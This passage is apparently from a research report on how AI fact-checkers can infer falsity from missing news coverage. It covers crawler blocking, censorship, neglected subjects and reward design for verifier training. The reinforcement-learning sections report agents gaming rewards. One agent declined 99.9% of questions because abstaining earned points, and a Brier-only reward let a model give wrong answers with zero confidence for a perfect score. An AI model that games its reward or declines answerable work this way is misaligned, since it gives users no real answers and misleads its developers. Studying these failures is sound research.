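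Blocking is less common elsewhere. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker from a news-industry standards body, puts the blocking rates for OpenAI's two programs at 20% and 25%. Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate* (2026) reports that 30% of 263 South African news sites blocked at least one AI crawler in May 2026, and that small outlets rarely did. So the local paper that might report a village council's vote could be easier for a verifier to access than a national one.

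Some fact-checkers also block crawlers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations did so and 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

Blocked crawlers matter most for an exclusive. Suppose only one large newspaper would report a story if it were true, and a verifier with access to the newspaper would find the report 80% of the time. Without blocking, an empty search would lower the probability that the story is true from 20% to 5%. If there is a 49% chance that the newspaper blocks the verifier's crawler, an empty search lowers the probability only to 13%.

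The true loss is probably smaller than this, because blocks don't always keep AI companies from getting the pages. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* notes that AI companies can ignore a robots.txt file or get the pages from another company that copied them, and that publishers make mistakes in the files. A later BuzzStream study examined 4 million citations in answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI services. Blocking a site's pages was only weakly related to how often these services cited the site, according to PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations, new data shows why* (2026).

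None of these figures account for paywalls. A verifier could confirm that the dam burst from a headline outside the paywall, but might need the full article to check the death toll.

A verifier can detect much of this problem by reading a site's robots.txt file, which is public, and by checking whether its search tool returns any recent articles from the newspaper. If it returns none, the lack of coverage from that newspaper is not evidence against the story.

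### Subjects that newsrooms neglect

An outlet can be open, local and up to date and still miss most events of a certain kind. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* gives the example of Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s. A co-worker tells him that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. Jim doesn't believe it because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. The co-worker is right, but racial injustice has kept the paper from reporting the stops.

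Bayruns García describes two ways this can happen. One is prejudice in the newsroom. A reporter who wrongly distrusts Black residents, who are most likely to know about the stops, won't investigate. The other is that outlets that do report on racial injustice often have less money, and so fewer reporters and readers. Either is enough by itself, so hiring fairer reporters at the *Free Press* might not help a reader who depends on a paper he never sees on the newsstand.

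In the late 1820s, the *New-York Evening Post* described enslaved people on Southern plantations as mostly contented. *Freedom's Journal*, a Black-owned newspaper in the same city, published evidence against this, but it had less money than its white-owned rivals and lasted only from 1827 to 1829. Someone who relied on the *Post* might have concluded from its silence about such evidence that plantations were not especially cruel.

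The gap is hard for Jim to notice because he would normally learn what the police do from newspapers, and he can't easily use the same newspapers to find out what they leave out. Bayruns García considers the objection that Jim is justified anyway, because the *Free Press* is reliable about news in general, and replies that Jim doesn't realise his paper could be unreliable on this subject, and that racial injustice is part of the reason he doesn't.

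The objection raises a practical problem for verifiers, who must decide how narrowly to describe the subject, much as they must choose a comparison class for a prior. "News about Detroit", "news about Detroit's police" and "complaints by Black drivers about Detroit's police" are all fair descriptions, and the newspaper's coverage could be good for the first and terrible for the last. A cautious verifier would use the narrowest description for which it can get any evidence about coverage.

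Coverage can be missing even where there is no injustice. In his column, Goldberg recalls a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. Gradual changes often get little coverage because they don't become news on any particular day. The dam burst is a single, dramatic event, so a lack of coverage is much better evidence against it than against a pattern of police stops or a slow fall in poverty.

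### Censorship

Coverage is sometimes missing because people choose not to publish. When Iran attacked Dubai in the first days of the war, tourists sheltered in hotel garages and European governments arranged evacuation flights, but many influencers in the city posted that Dubai was safe. The EBU article reports that the United Arab Emirates has strict rules about what people may publish, and that some well-known Germans there took posts down because they were unsure what was allowed. A verifier that treated residents' posts as an independent source of news would have taken their silence as stronger evidence than it was.

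Governments also put pressure on fact-checkers. The International Fact-Checking Network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. Nearly three in ten had faced pressure, restrictions or interference from government authorities, and about a fifth had faced lawsuits in 2025. Fact-checkers had also cut back in every subject area the survey covered.

Censorship misleads more than an ordinary gap in coverage because it can silence every local source at once. Suppose the dam is in a country whose government has a 50% chance of suppressing all reports of a disaster like this. An empty search would then lower the story's probability from 20% to about 14%, instead of 6%. Checking ten more national newspapers wouldn't help, because the same order would have silenced them all.

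A verifier can still look for evidence the censor doesn't control. In the Iran war, analysts used commercial satellite images to confirm damage at the Natanz nuclear site and an oil refinery in Saudi Arabia. They could also see airspace closing and tanker traffic slowing. For the dam, a verifier could look for satellite images of the valley or reports from a country downstream.

### Could a verifier detect these gaps?

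The checks for time and access are simple enough for a program to run every time. Checking for language gaps is harder, but a verifier can at least confirm that its results include pages in the local language from nearby outlets.

For neglected subjects, an AI fact-checker could test a source against known cases. Before relying on the *Detroit Free Press* about police stops, for instance, it could take court settlements over police misconduct and check how many of those cases the paper had reported before they reached court. The test would still overstate how well the paper covers misconduct, because it leaves out the cases that nobody uncovered, which matter most. Complaint records and surveys of residents would reduce this bias but not eliminate it.

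Relying on one specialist source carries a similar risk. Factnameh is the only Persian-language fact-checker that has signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles. It published 92 fact-checks and investigations between the start of the Iran war and the ceasefire on 8 April, and ASL19 counted 560 Grok replies that mentioned it during that time. Those mentions are an encouraging sign that a chatbot can find good local sources. But one small newsroom can examine only a tiny share of the claims in a war, so a verifier shouldn't conclude anything about a claim from the fact that Factnameh hasn't covered it.

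If a verifier gave silence less weight in censored countries, people could exploit this by setting invented stories there. A false report of a burst dam in a closed country would get NEI, while the same report about a dam near London would get "refuted". The verdicts should differ, since the evidence is weaker in the first case, but this method will therefore fail to refute some invented stories.

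### What do wrong verdicts do to readers?

When an AI fact-checker wrongly denies a story because it found no coverage, the denial can mislead more people than the missing coverage itself. Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that people tend to trust a machine more than a stranger online. The CJR article adds that answers like Perplexity's may persuade users that someone has manipulated them when they have only read the news.

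In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of fact-checks on how 2,159 Americans judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group rated whether each headline was accurate, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, some could choose whether to see them, and some saw fact-checks by people.

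ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, wrote its fact-checks from memory. It correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and expressed uncertainty about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only 3, called 4 false and gave no clear verdict on 13.

Among people who had to read ChatGPT's fact-checks, belief in true headlines it had called false was 12.75 percentage points lower than in the control group, and belief in false headlines it gave an uncertain verdict on was 9.12 points higher. Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks improved this by 18 points. Most of that improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, so human fact-checks may have worked better mainly because they confirmed the true headlines.

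The first effect points to the risk of over-closure, and the second suggests that under-closure does harm too. ChatGPT's unsure answers often said that something was possible but that it had no information on whether it had happened. Some readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. They could read an NEI verdict on the dam story the same way.

If the dam story has a 6% chance of being true, calling it false would wrongly lower belief in it by 12.75 points 6% of the time, or 0.8 points on average. An unsure answer would wrongly raise belief in it by 9.12 points the other 94% of the time, or 8.6 points on average. By this rough measure, answering "unsure" does about ten times as much harm as calling the story false.

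That ratio is tentative because the two effects come from only four and two headlines respectively, and readers may react differently to a modern verifier that lists its searches. The calculation also treats all mistaken beliefs as equally bad. Someone in the valley who disbelieves a real flood may drown, which is worse than the money someone may lose to a fake charity after believing in an invented one. A verifier therefore has reason to be more cautious about denying a disaster when the person asking lives near it.

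But a verifier that never rejected an invented event would be of little use when so many people ask chatbots about fake content. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims, even after the charity had published articles about them. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports better results from a test by NPR and NewsGuard, in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

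More specific wording in a verdict might reduce both kinds of harm. A verifier could replace "that didn't happen" or "it is possible" with a statement that a search of three news agencies and the emergency service at 8 a.m. found no report of a burst dam, and that a real burst would probably have been reported by then. DeVerna and colleagues did not test a message like this, so how readers would respond is still unknown.

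## How can a verifier be trained to use missing corroboration?

A verifier can tell readers which agencies it searched and when a report should have appeared only if it has worked out and recorded both. Instructions can make it do this without changing the model. Training on chosen examples changes how the model judges evidence, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its attempts, can also change how it searches. Researchers have tried all three methods on related problems, such as recognizing when a passage doesn't settle a claim. None of the studies below trained a verifier to reject a claim because an expected report was missing.

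### Planning the search before running it

Before it searches, the verifier should write down who would report the event and how soon. It should then search those sources, log every query and its outcome, and estimate the chance that these searches would have found a report of a real event. The sources should be listed first because a verifier that lists them after an empty search can choose ones that fit the verdict it was already likely to give. For the dam, the plan might list a report from the emergency service within an hour and reports from two news agencies within three. For the school, it might list the council's minutes within a month, so finding nothing the next morning would be only weak evidence against the claim.

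Published tools do parts of this. Mike Caulfield, who co-wrote a book with Sam Wineburg on checking online information, turned lateral reading into a long prompt for chatbots. The version in Caulfield's *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released* instructs the model to propose four searches, which the user can change, before it first builds a table of sources. It also instructs the model to search in other languages where relevant, rate its evidence from 1 to 5, and look in later rounds for a source that disagrees with the majority. In Panke's interview *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets*, Caulfield says the prompt also has the model check its planned searches for bias and revise them.

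The prompt has no step for asking who would have reported an event. Its ratings apply to evidence the model has found, so they don't help when a search finds nothing. The post also gives no accuracy figures, although Caulfield ran nearly 1,000 prompts and checked every line of about 150 answers. The checks revealed a serious fault in another model, Gemini 2.5, which began to invent links around the tenth or eleventh link in an answer. Caulfield later removed the line that gave a fact-checker's likely verdict because users fixated on it. Caulfield's page */projects/* describes the current version, Deep Background, as a "contextualization prompt" that leaves conclusions to the user.

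A 2025 competition called DRAGUN tests something similar with independent judges. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) explains that each system reads a news article, lists ten questions a careful reader should investigate, and writes a 250-word report. Judges compare the results with a list of what an informed reader should know. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026), which describes one entry, says the questions should prompt readers to think about bias, motives and the range of viewpoints. "Who else would have reported this?" would fit well with these questions. But the systems search a fixed collection of web pages, so the competition can't test whether they would notice missing coverage of very recent events.

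Eldifrawi and colleagues' system comes closest to a search plan. To find original documents, it lists the primary sources for a claim and puts that list, with the claim's date, into the search request. It doesn't estimate whether those sources would have published anything. A developer could supply some of the information needed for that estimate through the short source profiles that *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024) proposes. These describe a source's biases and tendencies, and could also include whether a local paper sends reporters to council meetings.

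Two other systems keep part of the search record. *ClaimCheck* turns a claim into questions and looks for answers in the top five search results for each. If no page helps, it reports the question as unanswerable to the model that gives the verdict, so that model's input at least shows that a search failed. The retrieval agent in *ToE* (2026) counts its searches and the supporting and opposing snippets they produce. A count of five searches and no snippets would show that the agent had found nothing, but it would not include an estimate of coverage.

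A system without such an estimate can end up with a crude rule. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) describes a verifier that returns only "supported" or "not supported" and uses the second label when reliable evidence is insufficient. The dam and the school would both get "not supported". The system also sets its searches to the United States, so a village council elsewhere would be even less likely to appear.

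The plan's final step, estimating the chance of finding a report, is still a proposal. CROWN-QA's certificate prompts, which made models describe coverage before answering, helped some models and hurt others, so asking a model for an estimate may not produce a good one.

### Training on evidence with parts removed

A developer can also teach a model to notice gaps by deleting parts of the evidence. For *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that removes whole sentences or optional phrases while keeping the text grammatical. For example, evidence that the film *Colombiana* came out on 1 October 2011 contradicts the claim that it came out on 1 October 2001. Without the year, the evidence no longer contradicts the claim.

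The researchers tested three small language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on shortened evidence passages for claims that all three had judged correctly with the full evidence. People then judged whether 3,000 of the shortened passages were still sufficient. The models agreed that 1,000 of these were sufficient, but people disagreed with them on 430. When all three models agreed that a passage was insufficient, people confirmed it 97% of the time. The models detected missing dates most often (63%) and missing adverbs least often (21%).

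That 97% made cheap training data possible. To train BERT, the program kept a shortened passage as an NEI example only if RoBERTa and ALBERT both classified it as insufficient. It also added an inconclusive sentence that shared many words with the claim to the original evidence. The combined text kept the original label, while the added sentence alone became another NEI example. The model therefore had to learn which words mattered, because adding the sentence didn't change the label.

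Atanasova and colleagues tried adding these examples to the ordinary training data and also tried using them for contrastive learning, which pushes the model's internal representations of sufficient and insufficient evidence apart. Both methods helped, but adding the examples to the training data usually helped more. Scores for detecting insufficient evidence rose by up to 17.8 F1 points out of 100, and ordinary fact-checking scores rose by up to 2.6.

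Later work applies the same idea to other gaps. NEI-CAP's mixed training uses several kinds of inconclusive evidence. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) removes from a copy of Wikipedia every passage that states the answer, then trains an agent to abstain after searching it. In all three studies, including the 2022 one, abstaining is the right response to the gap, so the training can't teach a verifier that missing reports count against the dam story.

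### Building examples from real silences

Deleting reports also can't teach a model how much coverage to expect for different kinds of events. If a developer deletes the reports of half of all true events, whatever their type, real dam bursts will lack reports as often as real council votes. The training examples need to include searches that found nothing even though no reports were deleted.

A developer could build them from past events. The true claims should come from records that don't depend on news coverage, such as a regulator's list of dam failures and the minutes of village councils. The developer would pair each true claim with false ones about the same kind of event in a similar place, on a date when no such event happened. They would run the same searches a fixed time after each alleged event and save the results. The model would see only these saved results, and the official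 record would determine the correct answer. The table shows invented results that match the earlier estimates for the dam and the school.

| | Dam bursts | Council votes |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 100 | 100 |
| True claims with an empty search | 27 | 90 |
| False claims | 400 | 400 |
| False claims with an empty search | 392 | 392 |
| Share of claims with an empty search that are true | 6% | 19% |

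Training a model to predict the answer from these snapshots would reward it for learning about coverage, because an empty search means something different in each column. The true claims with empty searches keep it from learning that finding nothing always means "false". *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a similar precaution for a model that chooses between options. The model's training questions sometimes include an option to abstain, but the option's presence never indicates whether it is correct. Deadly dam bursts near cities are too rare to fill the first column, so a developer would have to include other disasters, such as bridge collapses and large fires.

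Hindsight could spoil such data. If a developer searches for an old event today, the pages may have changed, and the search ranking reflects later attention. *ClaimCheck* excludes pages posted or updated after the claim, which removes some of this hindsight but doesn't restore the old ranking. Saving searches now and waiting to learn which claims were true would be safer. A set of past events from news archives would have a different flaw, because it would include only events that got coverage.

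The event may also be in the model's training data. Eldifrawi and colleagues addressed this by including 196 claims that appeared after the release of two of the models they tested. They also found 57 AVeriTeC cases in which three models agreed on a verdict that contradicted the label, and they attributed the conflict to outdated or incomplete evidence in the benchmark. To train a verifier on missing corroboration, a developer should use later records to establish whether the event happened, but never to decide what a search at 8 a.m. would have found.

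### What do search agents learn from rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task and a program scores them. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The result depends heavily on what the program counts as success.

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained a verifier that can search Wikipedia up to three times. It gets up to 2 points for a correct label, 1 for following the required format, and up to 1 for overlap with the annotators' evidence. A correct "supported" or "refuted" label earns 2 points if the verifier cites all the annotators' evidence, 1 point if it cites more than half, and none otherwise. A correct "not enough information" (NEI) label earns 2 points regardless of the evidence cited.

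This reward discourages lucky guesses, and the training raised joint accuracy, the researchers' stricter measure, by up to 30 percentage points. But it also discourages any inference from missing corroboration. A verifier that correctly refuted a claim without finding the annotators' evidence would earn only the format point, the same as for a properly formatted wrong answer. A developer could change this by accepting a log of well-chosen searches as evidence for a refutation. The program could use saved snapshots to check whether the verifier had searched the outlets that reported similar real events. None of the work described here has tested such a reward. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) uses AVeriTeC's four labels for an agent that gathers evidence in several steps, so its data would include the annotators' cautious treatment of missing announcements.

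Rewarding only correct answers teaches an agent to guess, because wrong answers and abstentions both earn nothing. Rewarding abstention as well can teach it to decline almost everything. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a search agent 1 point for a right answer and 0.05 for declining. Without earlier training on example searches, the agent soon declined 99.9% of questions, since declining is much easier than searching. Adding unanswerable questions to the training had unpredictable effects. When they made up 30% of the training questions, the agent declined 52% of test questions without the earlier training on example searches and 2% with it.

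Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward that varied by question. Declining to answer earned more on questions that an earlier version of the agent usually got wrong, and less whenever the agent was declining too often overall. The agent's answers were right 66% of the time, up from 56%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55% to 53%. But this reward depends on the agent's ability, not on coverage. If an agent had often failed on claims about sudden disasters, it would learn to decline on the dam story too. Zhang and colleagues also warn that such an agent may decline more questions about groups and cultures that are underrepresented in its training data.

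Yang and colleagues combined a penalty for wrong answers with training on how to search. A larger model first produced example searches using hints about which articles to read, and the agent learned from these searches with the hints removed. The agent then practised on altered copies of Wikipedia. Some contained up to eight rewordings of a false claim, some contained rewordings of the true one, and some lacked the answer. The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model.

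| Version | Correct answers that eight false copies overturned | Found the original evidence despite eight copies | Abstained when the evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 59% | 7% | 49% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 68% | 16% | 1% |
| EchoSpec | 29% | 26% | 38% |

EchoSpec made the agent search past repeated claims, which would help a verifier in a data void, but it didn't teach the agent much about missing evidence. The agent abstained on 38% of questions when the evidence was missing and on 28% when it was present, so it barely distinguished the two situations. The untrained model abstained more often than the agent when evidence was missing, but it also tended to abstain more in general.

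### Learning to trust a source's reputation

Fact-checking agents can learn habits that their reward doesn't specify. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (September 2026) tested how models respond to labels that rate each source's reliability as high or low. They swapped the two labels, left every passage and source name unchanged, and examined verdicts in which the model was confident before or after the swap.

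Across tests, the swap changed 4% to 23% of these verdicts for Qwen3 models and 16% to 50% for Veri-R1. Reinforcement learning made the problem worse in the larger Qwen3 model, which has 8 billion parameters. On claims from AVeriTeC, it raised the share of changed verdicts from 10.5% to 15%, although the reward did not depend on reliability labels. The training data may have contributed, because every training claim with a low-rated source had the label "refuted".

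Su and colleagues want the labels to affect a model's confidence and its decision to search further, but never its verdict. But when the prompt included this rule, the share of changed verdicts in a trained 4-billion-parameter model rose from 8.9% to 20%, mostly through switches to or from NEI. The share probably rose because the prompt also advised models to ask for more searching when all the sources had low ratings.

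The remedy was to show the model each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with swapped ones, and reward it for giving the same verdict both times. This lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's rate from 8.9% to 7.8% without reducing its accuracy. The rate fell significantly in four of six tests, by 7% to 35% of its starting value. Rewards for reacting sensibly to source reliability didn't help in the main test. The remedy had no detectable effect in the 8-billion-parameter model, and it didn't reduce outright reversals between "supported" and "refuted" in either model.

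The rule that reliability must never affect the verdict is debatable. By Bayes' rule, a news agency's report of a dam burst should count for far more than an anonymous blog's, and answering NEI is reasonable if only the blog has reported it. Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible, so they count reversals separately. A reversal is much harder to defend, because learning that a supporting source is unreliable gives a checker less reason to believe the claim but no evidence against it.

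A source's reputation is an even worse guide to what its silence means. A highly rated national newspaper may never report on village councils, so its silence about the school means almost nothing. Paired training could teach a model when silence matters if the developer reversed the goal and rewarded different probabilities for the two versions of an example. Both versions would have the same claim and the same empty search, but one would state that the council publishes its decisions within an hour and the other that it takes months. This is also only a proposal.

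### Rewarding honest probabilities

Even with good examples, a reward based only on labels would teach a verifier to give the same answer to claims that differ in how likely they are to be false. After an empty search, the dam story is 94% likely to be false and the school story 81%. If the labels come from the official record and abstaining earns nothing, answering "false" to both earns the highest expected reward. A developer can avoid this by having the verifier state a probability and scoring that probability.

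A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it really holds. The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, is the standard example. Suppose that a claim has probability *p* of being true and the verifier states *q*. Its expected penalty is:

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The verifier can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. For the dam, stating 6% gives an expected penalty of 0.056, compared with 0.060 for stating 0% and 0.076 for stating 20%. The verifier therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it actually estimates, although it still has to work out that 6% is the right figure.

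This method has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer it is rating. A model can give an obviously wrong answer, state 0% confidence in it, and get a perfect Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports something close to this. In one test, a model trained on the Brier score alone got fewer than 1% of questions right, and in another, a small Qwen model abstained on 94%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a fix called RLCR, which rewards both correct answers and honest confidence by adding a point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. A verifier that only estimates whether a given claim is true can't use this loophole, because it doesn't choose the claim.

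Scores for probabilities are closely related to scores for verdicts. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) set a threshold *τ* and gave 1 − *τ* points for a right answer, −*τ* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The expected score for answering is *p* − *τ*, where *p* is now the chance of being right, so a model should answer only when *p* exceeds *τ*. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging a similar reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 produces a Brier-type score. A verifier trained on probabilities can therefore serve users with different thresholds.

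The incentive alone may not be enough. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in four ways and found no consistent gain. Three used the reward above but differed in how they compared the model's attempts or varied the threshold. The fourth always scored answers as if the threshold were 0.75. Leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector to estimate whether each answer was right worked better. On one set of trivia questions, the selector let the system answer 31% of questions, up from 20% with a simpler filter, while the share of wrong answers fell from 23% to 14.5%. On a second set, which the selector hadn't been trained on, the system would have scored higher by never answering. A similar selector for a verifier could take the claim, the search plan and the log as input, but a developer would have to test it on new kinds of events.

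### When should a verifier answer "false"?

The threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that answering NEI costs 1 unit, wrongly calling a true claim false costs 10, and correctly calling a claim false costs nothing. If the claim has probability *p* of being true, the expected cost of answering "false" is 10*p*. That is less than 1 only when *p* is below 10%. In general, the verifier should answer "false" when:

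$$p < \frac{\text{cost of NEI}}{\text{cost of wrongly answering “false”}}$$

At 6%, calling the dam story false has an expected penalty of 0.6, so the verifier should reject the story. At 19%, calling the school story false has an expected penalty of 1.9, so the verifier should answer NEI. The same rule gives both verdicts, and neither requires counter-evidence.

How harmful an error is can depend on the reader. If wrongly denying a disaster to someone who lives below the dam is 50 times as bad as abstaining, the threshold falls to 2%, and the verifier should answer NEI and keep searching. The threshold for "supported" depends instead on how bad it is to confirm a false claim. The 95% used earlier would be right if that were 20 times as bad as abstaining.

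The training reward has to reflect how much worse a wrong answer is than abstaining. Yang and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer backed by evidence, 0 for abstaining and −*λ* for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining once the chance of being right exceeds *λ*/(1 + *λ*). They set *λ* to 0.1, which encourages an agent to answer when it is only just over 9% sure. A verifier that must be 90% sure before it answers "false" would need a *λ* of 9.

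They also prove that a standard training method can cancel the penalty. The method divides the scores for each group of attempts by how much they vary. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, that variation grows in proportion to *λ*, so the model gets the same training signal whether *λ* is 0.1 or 9. Yang and colleagues skip the division for this reason.

A developer also has to check that claims given a 6% probability of being true turn out true about 6% of the time, which requires a large sample. If 6% of a sample of 100 such claims are true, the 95% margin of error is nearly 5 percentage points, too wide to rule out a true rate above 10%. With 400 claims, the margin shrinks to about 2.3 points.

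The check should cover well-reported and poorly reported events separately. In the table of invented snapshots, 13% of claims with empty searches are true. A verifier that stated 13% for each of them would look perfectly calibrated overall, but it would never reject the dam story. Its average Brier penalty would be 0.113, compared with 0.109 for a verifier that correctly stated 6% for well-reported events and 19% for poorly reported ones. The difference is so small that a model might need many examples to learn to separate the two groups, and a developer who looked only at the average score could easily miss that it hadn't learned to.
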